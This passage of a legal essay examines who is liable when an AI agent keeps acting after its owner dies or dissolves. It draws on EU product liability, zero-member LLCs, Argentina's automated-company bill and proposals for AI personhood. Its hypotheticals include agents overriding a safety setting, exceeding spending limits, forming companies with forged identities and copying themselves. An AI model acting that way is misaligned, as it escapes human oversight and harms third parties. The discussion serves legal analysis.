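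California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. The court can rule on these claims and remedies without deciding whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care or whether a model is a product, which a private victim would need to know. Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT is more likely to reach those questions, since two of its ten counts are for negligence and two are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

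OpenAI was also running the experiment itself and could have stopped it. If California wins, the reasoning would apply most easily to a vendor that can still reach an agent through its own servers after the customer dies, and much less easily to the developer of a model that a customer downloaded before dying.

### The new EU rules on defective software

In Europe, some victims will soon be able to claim without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original date, "after 9 December", which a correction in May 2026 changed to "after 8 December". Older products generally stay under the previous directive, which doesn't mention software.

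Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A victim has to check that the relevant country has done so, because a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. If the country is late, the victim may have to sue it for failing to act.

Suppose an AI agent manages the heating in a man's flat. He dies, nobody cancels the service, and a month later the agent overrides a safety setting and starts a fire that does €30,000 of damage next door. The neighbour must prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the fire. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour needs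 to show only that the agent was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the fire, and the court will then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

The owner's death does not reduce the neighbour's claim. Under article 13, a manufacturer owes the full amount even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage, so it cannot deduct the dead owner's share. Article 15 also prevents it from limiting its liability to the neighbour by contract. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, unless the defect lies in software or missing safety updates that remained under its control. If an agent depends on the manufacturer's servers, its software would normally count as under the manufacturer's control.

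More than one company can count as the manufacturer. ActuIA points out that a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault even if another company built it. The model developer may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the vendor's instructions.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the neighbour can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the neighbour can sue a fulfilment service provider, which the directive defines as a business that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. This is much less useful to someone harmed by downloaded software than to the buyer of a faulty heater. If the neighbour cannot identify any liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable if it fails to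 name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online marketplace can be liable on the same terms if it presented the product as though it were the supplier.

When all of these parties are insolvent or have "ceased to exist", article 8(5) allows member states to compensate victims through an existing scheme or a new one, "preferably not funded by public revenue". This is the directive's only provision that directly addresses a missing defendant, and it is optional.

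The directive would not help either of the main victims described so far. It entitles natural persons to compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used professionally. The client with the deleted shop database is a business, and the café's wholesaler has only lost money. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include an agent that a hobbyist published before dying.

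A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some claims outside these rules easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring the directive back.

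### Who would claim an ownerless agent?

Someone who takes control of an agent is responsible for using it carefully from then on. A victim would have to prove that this person controlled the agent when the harm occurred, and the best defence is that the harm occurred before they took control. Profiting from an agent without controlling it doesn't generally make a person liable for its wrongs. But if the agent took the victim's money and gave it away, the victim can usually demand it back from the recipient. Someone who paid a fair price in good faith is much safer from such a claim.

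Fagan wants the law to ensure there is always such a person. When an agent can be traced, he relies on accession, the principle that a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest to the owner of the savings. By the same reasoning, copies that the café's agent made of itself would belong to the café owner's estate. Accession also underlies his rule that an untraceable agent on a private server belongs to whoever uses the server.

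The economic argument for accession is that it easily identifies a single owner and encourages people to build useful systems, because they keep the proceeds. If the link to the creator is lost, for instance because the company that made the agent has dissolved, Fagan prefers first possession, the rule by which hunters acquire wild animals. Whoever gains access to the agent first can then sell it to the person who values it most. He accepts that competitors may waste effort racing each other and that legislators would have to relax the laws against hacking.

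Fagan sees no advantage in making the government the automatic owner. The government would have no control until someone secured the agent, and without competitors it would have little reason to hurry. The English rule on *bona vacantia* supports his point, since the Crown can own a dissolved company's agent for years without looking for it. He would let the government compete with everyone else for ownership. He would also pay a bounty to whoever first captured or eliminated an agent that was malicious or not worth claiming.

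Fagan does not work out who pays for harm the agent has already done. In the United States, someone who buys a business's assets does not usually take on its debts, with exceptions for fraud and for a buyer that merely continues the old business. A rule for ownerless agents could follow or depart from that approach. Suppose an agent has $20,000 in its wallet and code worth $5,000, its past victims are owed $60,000, and capturing it costs $3,000.

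| Rule for the person who captures the agent | That person's gain or loss | What past victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| Takes on all past claims | Loses $38,000, so nobody tries | Nothing |
| Takes on no past claims | Gains $22,000 | Nothing |
| Pays past claims up to the agent's value | Loses $3,000, so nobody tries | Nothing |
| Recovers costs, keeps a 20% reward and hands over the rest | Gains $5,000 | $17,000, or about 28 cents on the dollar |

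No sensible person would claim an agent along with its debts unless the bounty exceeded $38,000. Even the rule that heirs and shareholders owe no more than they received would fail here, because a claimant, unlike an heir, has to spend money to take over the agent. The last rule resembles maritime salvage, in which someone who rescues a ship earns a reward out of its value but does not become its owner. It seems the best of the four for an agent with money. For an agent that has no money and keeps attacking other computers, only a bounty would work, and the payer would have to make sure that claimants had not released the agent themselves.

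### Stray dogs and escaped tigers

Fagan uses animal law to decide who owns a stray agent. Animal law on liability for damage is at least as useful. In both England and the United States, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully they kept it. The keeper of a dog is often liable without fault only if they knew that this particular dog was dangerous, though many American states have stricter statutes. By analogy, an agent built to find weaknesses in computer networks would be treated like a tiger, and the café's ordering agent like a dog. An owner who had already seen the ordering agent ignore a spending limit would be like a keeper who knew their dog was dangerous.

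Under England's Animals Act 1971, if an animal no longer has an owner or anyone in possession of it, its last keeper remains responsible until someone else becomes the keeper. A similar rule for AI agents would prevent people from escaping liability by abandoning them. It would help less after a death, because ownership passes immediately to an executor or the Public Trustee, who may not know the agent exists.

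The act also protects a person who takes in a stray only to prevent damage or to return it, who does not become its keeper for that reason alone. English law does not similarly protect an official who seizes a dissolved company's wallet in an emergency, or a host that isolates a suspicious agent. Extending the rule to them would be a modest reform, and more useful than a bounty when somebody already has the power to stop the agent.

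The comparison with animals fails when they return to the wild. American law has sometimes released the keeper of a native wild animal from liability once the animal has escaped and returned to its natural state. The keeper can also lose ownership. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), which Fagan cites, a sea lion's owner could not reclaim it from a fisherman who had caught it about two weeks after its escape. An AI agent has no natural state to return to. People created every risk it poses, so there is much less reason to release them from liability after it has been missing for a while.

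### Strict liability or fault?

Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, is attractive once the principal has gone, because the person who could explain how the agent was set up is dead and its records may have disappeared with the account. The European Union says in the recitals to its directive that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risk fairly. Economists add that negligence law holds people liable only if they ran an agent carelessly, whereas strict liability also makes them consider whether running it is worth the risk.

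Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could discourage people from using agents unless there are practical ways to manage and insure against it. Strict liability may also do little to deter deployers who have few assets. Someone with $5,000 to leave has little financial reason to worry about an agent that might do $1 million of damage after their death, because neither they nor their heirs will pay most of it.

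The two approaches may differ less in practice than they seem to. Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the software. Similarly, if an agent is still trading eight months after its owner's death, a court could infer from the dates alone that somebody failed to give it a stopping rule, and could ask the vendor to explain why.

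The case for strict liability is strongest against the vendor of an agent designed to run unattended, at least for injury and property damage, because the vendor, unlike a dead owner, can build in a pause, spread the cost over all its customers and buy insurance. The case is weakest against hosts and banks, which would have to monitor or refuse many harmless customers to protect themselves. For them, fault after a clear warning is a better test. If the vendor has also dissolved, the victim will recover nothing from it under either standard, and will need insurance the vendor bought while it existed or a compensation fund of the kind article 8(5) permits.

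## Companies with no human members or managers

A company can own money, be sued and outlive its founder, so some legal scholars have asked whether one could consist of an AI agent and no people. An agent in such a company would not lose its principal when a person died.

### Bayern's zero-member company

Shawn Bayern, the law professor who doubts that agency law suits algorithms, described a way to do this under existing US law in his 2014 article *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. He used the limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts. The members set most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method has three steps:

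1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever actions a particular program chooses.
3. She resigns as a member, and nobody takes her place.

The LLC is a legal person, and its own rules oblige it to do what the program decides, so the program gains most of the practical benefits of personhood without being a legal person itself. Through the company it can hold property, make contracts and sue. Fagan cites Bayern's article for the related point that banks could let accounts deal with each other on proof of a passcode, with no functional need for a person's name on the account.

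A death can accidentally leave a company with no members. Under the uniform LLC statute, a member who dies stops being a member, so if the café's owner had been the only member of an LLC, her death would have had the same effect as Bayern's third step.

### The ninety-day rule and two ways round it

The main obstacle to keeping an LLC going with no members is section 701 of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted in some form. Under that section, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. It then has to wind up, and its agent is in the same position as the agent of any other dissolved company.

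Bayern argues that the members can contract out of the ninety-day rule. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change, and this rule is not on the list. An agreement could therefore provide that the company continues indefinitely without members.

In his other route, the founder forms two LLCs with the same kind of operating agreement, makes each a member of the other and resigns from both. Each LLC still has one member, the other LLC, so the rule's ninety-day period never begins.

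In 2018, Matthew Scherer, who is otherwise sympathetic to applying agency law to AI, disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. Their text gives good reasons to doubt that reading. The uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is odd for one to govern a company that has none. The ninety days seem meant for finding a replacement, since the current version of the act lets the people entitled to the company's profits admit a new member during that period. Delaware's statute is even harder to reconcile with Bayern's reading, because it defines an LLC as having one or more members. It does let the last member's personal representative continue the company, ordinarily within 90 days, which is what the café owner's executor would want.

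The circular version, in which two companies own each other, is harder to defeat because each company has a member. A judge who disliked it would have to find that it was a sham or order the companies to dissolve on some other ground. No court appears to have ruled on either version.

Such companies also face practical obstacles. To get a federal tax number, a company must name an individual as its "responsible party", and US banks generally ask a new business customer to identify a person who controls it. A founder can meet both requirements before she leaves. Her name then stays on the forms although she no longer controls the company, which helps the company but could cause her serious problems.

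### Why states may not close the route

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that programs could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, not only American LLCs, and that governments would find it very hard to prevent this.

American states compete for company registrations because they earn fees from them. Courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal affairs, so a company can register in a permissive state and do business in a strict one. If California required every LLC to have a human manager, companies that did not want one could register elsewhere or move their existing registration. California would lose their fees, but they could still do business there. A state that doesn't know who controls its registered companies also can't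 tell which of them have no human controller.

LoPucki expected these companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is the greatest advantage. A registered company would also give a program an identity, letting it trade without revealing that it was a program.

One reply to LoPucki is that Congress can override the states, as it did in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their human owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so his point about what governments know is about as strong as when he made it. Another reply is that he overestimates how much a company would help a program commit crimes. The program could already use stolen accounts, a cryptocurrency wallet or a human front man, and registering a company creates a public record that investigators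 can use. That seems right for outright crime, but a zero-member company is more useful for lawful or borderline business, where customers and banks want a legal entity to contract with.

Fagan gives a commercial reason to doubt that such companies will become common soon. Managers are valuable because circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw, and he observes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion. He expects businesses to start by splitting narrow routines off into separate entities governed by detailed instructions in a charter or contract. He thinks that as discretion shrinks, the remaining manager comes to resemble a trustee who protects property more than a director who makes business decisions.

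### Where the link to the owner breaks

Fagan's example of such a routine is an automated newsletter. A program collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers, takes their payments and pays its own bills. If the record of who owns it were lost and nobody knew whose it was, the newsletter would continue exactly as before.

Fagan worries mainly about tax. An ownerless program that prepared simple tax returns might pay no tax on its income and so undercut an identical service with an owner. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes when they could renounce ownership and keep using its services. Cowen also suggests that nobody owns the agents that another agent creates without instructions to do so. Fagan disagrees and would apply the ordinary property rules of accession and first possession to them.

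Suppose the newsletter copies a publisher's articles without permission and a court awards the publisher $40,000, but whichever company owns the newsletter has only $15,000.

| Situation when the copying happens | Who owns the newsletter | Whom the publisher can pursue |
|---|---|---|
| The founder runs it in her own name | The founder | The founder, for everything |
| She has put it in an LLC and is the only member | The LLC | The LLC, which can pay $15,000; the founder too, if she took part in the copying |
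| She has resigned and the LLC has no human member | The LLC | The LLC, which can pay $15,000; the founder only for what she did before leaving |
| As above, and the records linking her to the LLC are gone | The LLC | The LLC, which can pay $15,000; the founder in principle, if anyone can find her |
| There was never a company, and the records are gone | Probably still the founder or her heirs, but nobody can prove it | Whoever controls it now, if anyone does |

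The founder gives up ownership of the newsletter when she transfers it to the company, and control when she resigns, but she remains responsible for what she has already done. If she set the program to copy whole articles and then left, the publisher could argue that her instructions caused infringement that occurred months later. If she took $30,000 out of the company shortly before resigning, knowing that this would leave it unable to pay its debts, the uniform act allows recovery of the improper part for two years. In either case, the publisher must first connect her with the company, which is harder once she has left.

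The company also changes how Fagan's rule of first possession would apply. As long as the company exists, the newsletter has an owner, and a stranger who seizes the program takes the company's property. If the company dissolves and its records disappear, someone has to search for an owner again.

### A defendant with money, and nobody to question

A zero-member company is better for a victim than an agent with a wallet, because it has a name, an official address and assets that a court can order a bank to hand over. It can also buy insurance. A supplier doesn't need to know whether anyone has died, because its contract is with the company.

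Victims can recover only as much money as the company has. If a founder gave it $500 and a risky business to run, victims would have to share that $500. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, writes in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that AI agents could create hundreds of companies, each with its own limited liability. Courts can sometimes hold an ordinary company's directors or owners liable for its debts if they acted illegally. Knobel thinks this is unlikely to work when a company has no directors or owners.

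Like critics of AI trustees, he thinks penalties cannot deter an AI agent. This is a little too strong. A program built to increase its company's bank balance might well avoid conduct that led to fines, if it had information about them. But a fine cannot take more than the company owns, so a company with $500 can lose at most $500, whether the wrong is small or catastrophic.

Nobody in Bayern's company can vote to replace the program if it goes wrong, whereas shareholders can dismiss a bad director and beneficiaries can ask a court to remove a trustee. A court could appoint a receiver to take over, but a creditor or regulator would have to ask for one, and the receiver would still need the passwords.

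If the company were sued, the program would have to hire a lawyer, because American courts generally require companies to appear through one. Otherwise the company would lose by default, as Ooki DAO did. The claimant could obtain the program's logs but could not question a witness who knew why it had acted. A default judgment would help someone owed $10,000 by a company with $15,000, but it would be much less useful to someone who needs to know what the program did with their data.

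### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government was the first national government to make a serious attempt to legislate for such companies. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law, and President Javier Milei promoted the bill abroad as creating the "non-human corporation". El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that current Argentine law has no concept of a company without persons, whether human beings or legal persons that humans represent.

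According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill offers two formats, one for automated companies and one for DAOs.

Article 14 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's draft, lets any type of company adopt the label "automated company" if it pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage that its AI agents cause. Article 14 sets no minimum capital and requires no insurance.

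That article does not remove the need for members. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business, and the articles of association must identify them. However, a member can be another company, and article 24 expressly allows one single-member company to own another, so long chains of companies are possible. The rules on cross-holdings would determine whether two companies could own each other, as in Bayern's circular arrangement.

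Several other provisions affect someone trying to recover a loss:

- A company without a physical office must register an electronic address, and notices sent there bind it. This would have spared the CFTC its argument over Ooki DAO's chat box, though it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the messages.
- The public file on each company is free to consult but contains no financial information, so a supplier can find the members' names but not whether the company has any money.
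- A court can hold members or controllers liable if they use the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, without proof that they intended fraud. The bill tells courts to apply this exception narrowly.
- Anyone who lends their name to a hidden member is liable without limit once the company's own assets run out. A person whom an AI agent paid to pose as its founder would be taking a considerable risk.

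The DAO format, the *Sociedad Descentralizada Autónoma Operativa*, is for organisations that run on a blockchain or similar technology. It is the more autonomous of the two formats, but article 260 requires its administrators to be human and the public register to record their election and departure. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a human representative must act wherever the law requires a person's signature. A human promoter signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for obligations at formation.

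The promoter's liability covers only commitments made while the company is being set up, and outsiders can no longer pursue the promoter for them once the company is properly registered. If the DAO's agent deleted a client's database fourteen months later, the promoter would not be liable merely for having been the promoter.

### If the required human dies or resigns

If the promoter dies before registration, the debts would presumably fall on the promoter's estate. A death after registration makes little difference to outsiders.

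The death of a DAO's only administrator is more serious. Article 265 lists special grounds on which a DAO dissolves, such as permanent loss of access to its main program, but not the death or resignation of an administrator. The company would therefore probably continue without anyone who could sign for it. Its members would have to elect a replacement. Until they did, its agent could keep trading, and the company would answer for the results with whatever assets it had. English law has a similar weakness. Every English company must have at least one human director, but a company whose only director dies continues to exist, and the usual remedy is an official direction to appoint another.

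A separate bill on the website of Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would require every automated company to have a human compliance officer who lives in Argentina (article 21). If the post stayed vacant for more than thirty days, limited liability would be suspended for debts that arose during the vacancy. The administrators and any members who consented to or tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for those debts.

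Suppose the officer dies on 1 March. The company's agent runs up $8,000 of debt on 20 March and another $12,000 on 15 April, and the company appoints a new officer on 1 May. The members and administrators who let this happen would owe the $12,000 personally. They would probably owe the $8,000 too, because the text refers to all debts from the vacancy, not only those after the thirtieth day. If they had appointed someone by 25 March, they would personally owe neither amount.

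This incentive is well designed for a company with several members, since each has a reason to fill the post quickly, but it works badly for a company with only one. If the sole member was also the officer and the administrator, their death leaves nobody who could have tolerated the vacancy, except perhaps heirs who learn of the company and do nothing. The bill's other safeguards would then matter more. The bill would require larger or riskier automated companies to carry liability insurance, and all automated companies to keep records from which an investigator could reconstruct important automated decisions.

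### The arguments over the government's bill

Milei made his case in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026, with a contribution from Federico Sturzenegger, his minister of deregulation. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he argued that AI systems that act on their own judgement in unpredictable conditions could not exist without limited liability. He compared the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he sees as the origin of limited liability.

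The comparison supports automated companies that have human investors. People invested more readily in risky voyages when they could lose only their stake, and they may invest in AI agents for the same reason. The comparison is a poor argument for companies without human shareholders, which Milei also wants to permit. These companies have no investors to attract, so limited liability mainly shifts losses from the people who set them up to the people they harm.

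Experts consulted by the Spanish news agency EFE called the bill an unprecedented leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (Pessarini, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*). Under article 14, the company is the legal person and the AI remains something it uses, so the report is wrong to describe the bill as granting legal personality to AI. The charge of impunity is better founded, because victims of a company with few assets may have no one else to pursue. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) raises the more technical question of how a court should attribute intention and responsibility, and what counts as proof, when a business has no human operators.

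La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) noted that the historian Yuval Noah Harari also commented on the proposal. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari had worried that treating corporations as legal persons gives AI a route to wealth and political influence. Better compensation rules would not remove that danger, because it does not depend on any particular company causing harm.

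The Senate was debating the bill by 24 June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). In *Resolución Nº 14*, the provincial senate of Corrientes defended the provinces' powers against several of the bill's articles, including those on company registration. The proposal was still a bill at the end of September, when Culshaw (2026) reported analysts' alarm about it in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*.

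### No beneficial owner to name

Rules against money laundering depend on finding the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns, controls or benefits from a company. If one company owns another, a bank is supposed to follow the chain until it reaches a human. When it can't find an owner, the usual fallback is to record a senior manager. In a company with no human members or managers, the chain never reaches a human and there is no human manager to record.

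Knobel traces in stages how a company could end up with no human members or managers. A shoemaker first trades in his own name, then through a company he owns, then through layers of companies that conceal him, and later has an AI design those layers. At each of these stages, there is still a person behind the business. In the last stage, someone asks an AI agent only to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to sell shoes to test the design. It forms a company online with a false name and an invented passport, or buys an existing one. The person who gave the original instruction may know nothing about the company.

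Knobel presents this as a hypothetical but suspects that companies without humans may already exist, because few countries have public registers of beneficial owners where anyone could check. In Argentina, civil-society groups allege in FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026) that the reform would obscure who really owns a company. This complaint fits the automated company better than the DAO, because an automated company's published members may themselves be companies. A DAO's program must ensure that only members who have passed identity checks can hold or transfer a stake.

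Investigators need to know a company's owner so that they can find out where the money goes and have someone to arrest or to freeze out of the banking system. A defender of humanless companies could reply that the purpose of naming an owner is to trace the money, and that a program's transactions may be easier to trace than a person's. If every payment is on a public blockchain, investigators can follow it without a name. But a criminal could hide behind a company that officially has no beneficial owner by programming it to pay him through a series of purchases that looked like ordinary trade.

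Knobel proposes requiring every company to have at least one human, preferably a resident of the country, who would be liable if nobody else was. A police station, bank or licensed professional would confirm in person that this human exists, both when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. The repeat check would stop an agent from buying a ready-made company, and the requirement would also rule out circles of companies that own each other. The burden on honest founders would be small. But a check tied to changes of ownership would miss a death that nobody reports, so the register could still list a dead person as the one responsible human. The rule would work after the founder is gone only if the human had to confirm their role periodically, perhaps once a year.

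## Legal personhood for AI agents

In both Bayern's zero-member company and Argentina's automated one, the company is the legal person and the software is its tool. A more direct reform would make the AI agent itself a legal person. The agent could then own the money in its wallet, owe the wholesaler for the café's beans and appear in court under its own name, even after the person who set it up had died.

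No country has clearly granted legal personhood to an AI agent. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) found only one possible exception, Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. The Saudi government has never released a document confirming the grant, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt for a technology conference.

### Granting personhood in parts

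Legal scholars disagree about what makes something a legal person. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so almost anything could become one. Under the bundle theory, which he associates with the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and burdens, and lawmakers can assign some without the rest. A company, for example, can own property and make contracts but cannot vote. Solum's imagined AI trustee would have needed to hold title to property but not to marry.

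For the victim of an agent with no principal, the most obvious part of legal personhood to grant the agent is the capacity to be sued, but this is of little use alone. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) points out that an AI could be liable for civil wrongs only if it could also own property. Otherwise, a court could order the agent to pay $50,000 and the victim would have nothing to collect.

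The capacity to make contracts would help with the $1,200 order that the agent placed three days after the café's owner died. If the agent had authority, her estate would owe the money. If it did not, the agent would owe the wholesaler compensation for wrongly claiming authority, as a human agent would have under the old common-law rule. It could pay in full if it had $5,000 of its own.

None of these capacities depends on whether an AI can feel anything. Liebman separates the ethical case for personhood, which rests on what an AI might experience, from the pragmatic case, which is mostly about giving it duties. The argument for granting personhood because a principal has died or dissolved is entirely pragmatic.

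### An agent that outlives its owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), all affiliated with Google DeepMind, give the fullest version of that argument in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it harms someone. They argue that a court looking for a responsible person would not find one.

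Leibo and colleagues first consider a simpler solution, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. The sponsor could be an owner, who may sell or destroy the agent, or a guardian, who must manage its affairs for its benefit. But a living sponsor may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. If the sponsor dies or hides behind anonymous companies, a court has nobody to apply the rule to. They conclude that the law needs a default status for the agent itself, so that a court always has something it can identify, notify and penalise.

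Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents cite the arrest of ships as their main precedent. In maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody appears to defend the ship, the court can sell it and pay the claimant from the proceeds. A court could similarly seize an agent's money and "arrest" its software.

The comparison with a ship holds as far as money is concerned, but a ship is a better target than software because it is worth a great deal and there is only one of it. A court that seizes an agent's program may find that another copy is still running, and that nobody will pay much for the one it has. Arrest also works partly because shipowners and their insurers offer security to get the ship released, which a dead owner won't do.

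Leibo and colleagues also borrow from Roman law, under which a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the fund's value. The modern equivalent would be an escrow account or insurance policy attached to each agent. If the café's owner had set aside $5,000 this way, the wholesaler could have checked the fund before offering credit, and the owner's death would not have emptied it.

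The argument for legal personhood is weaker when an agent's owner has died, because the agent's wallet and code still belong to someone. The victim lacks an owner who knows about the agent, can stop it and has money. The argument is stronger when nobody can identify the agent's owner, or when an abandoned DAO set the agent up, because a court may then be unable to name anyone as responsible.

A default status would also require the law to decide what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that a court has to establish which AI caused a harm before anyone can be accountable for it. AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and what looks like a single agent is often several instances running on different models. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) compares this to the problem that the corporation solved for large enterprises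 by giving them a registered name and identifiable assets. Giving an AI agent a name is much easier than ensuring that the program using that name is still the one that caused the harm.

### Collars for some agents, incorporation for others

A more detailed scheme is modeled on medieval English law. The Charter of the Forest and related laws sorted dogs and wolves by how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner, with a remedy for each kind. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors would sort AI agents the same way, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). They call the safest and most domesticated agent a Pomeranian, and the most dangerous, which has no owner, a wolf.

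An agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" identifying the person responsible for it and describing what it can do. An agent with no identifiable principal could incorporate, which would give it its own legal identity. To use the open network, an incorporated agent would need assets or insurance to pay for harm it might cause. Boddy and his co-authors expect some ownerless agents to incorporate voluntarily to avoid losing access to the network, a process they call self-domestication.

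The inducement is the best idea in the scheme because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the agent first. A self-funding agent needs to rent computing power and reach customers. If hosts and payment companies refused to serve agents without a collar or a certificate of incorporation, an agent whose owner had died would have to get one or stop earning.

But nearly every host would have to refuse unidentified agents. If one host in twenty accepted them, as a decentralised network might, the agents would move there. The scheme also works better for agents with no identified owner than for those still identified with an owner who no longer oversees them. The café's agent would still carry the identification of a woman who had died. Unless that identification expired, every host would continue to accept the agent, and it would never need to incorporate.

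Someone would also have to supply the assets. An agent with $20,000 in its wallet could buy insurance, but the money presumably belongs to its dead owner's estate. Letting the agent use it to incorporate would take it from the owner's creditors and heirs without their consent. The scheme suits agents that have earned their own money, although under current law those earnings belong to the owner too.

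### One owner, a hundred entities

The most serious economic objection is that these new persons would be easy to create. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks whether people would still have a reason to be careful. Forming another AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide a business among many of them, each with very little money.

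If an owner puts $500,000 into AI entities and one of them causes $400,000 of harm, the victim's recovery depends on how the owner divided the money and on whether a court can combine the entities.

| How the owner divides $500,000 | Victim receives if the entities are separate | Victim receives if the court combines them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 entities with $5,000 each | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| 20 entities with $25,000 each | $25,000 | $400,000 |
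| 5 entities with $100,000 each | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 entity with $500,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

A minimum capital requirement for each entity does little about this. If the law required $5,000, all one hundred of the owner's entities in the first row would comply, and the victim would still lose $395,000. Raising the minimum to $100,000 would leave three-quarters of the victim's loss uncompensated. Zucca recommends combining liability across all entities under common control, which would pay this victim in full and leave the owner with $100,000.

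When the owner has died, the rule could still work if records showed that one person had controlled all hundred entities, since her estate would now hold them. The rule would be much harder to apply to an ownerless agent that had made a hundred copies of itself. A court would have to decide whether the copies controlled one another, perhaps by looking for a shared wallet or common instructions.

Combining the entities also doesn't help victims if all the entities run on the same defective model. If the defect makes each of the hundred cause $400,000 of harm, the victims lose $40 million. The entities hold $500,000 in total, so each victim receives 1.25 cents on the dollar whether or not the court combines the entities. Only the developer could have prevented the loss, and Zucca argues that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

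Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The lender must normally keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it still has a reason to refuse bad loans. An AI developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who never chose to invest and cannot price the risk. In the example, the entities leave $39.5 million unpaid. If the developer had to bear 5% of that, it would owe $1,975,000 and would save money by skipping a $3 million repair. Zucca finds that the developer would need to bear nearly all of the unpaid loss, or the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

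Rules on how much capital a developer must hold can fail in a similar way. Insurance regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A shared failure with a 1 in 500 chance each year falls outside that standard. A developer could meet the same standard while holding no capital against such a failure, and could go bankrupt if it occurred. The developer would therefore gain almost nothing by preventing it.

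Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law combined entities under common control, made developers pay for defects in their models, and judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These conditions are demanding, especially for developers who publish free models that anyone can download. If lawmakers adopted all of them, most victims of a defective model would have a solvent developer to sue and much less need for the agent to be a legal person.

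### Would it let people off?

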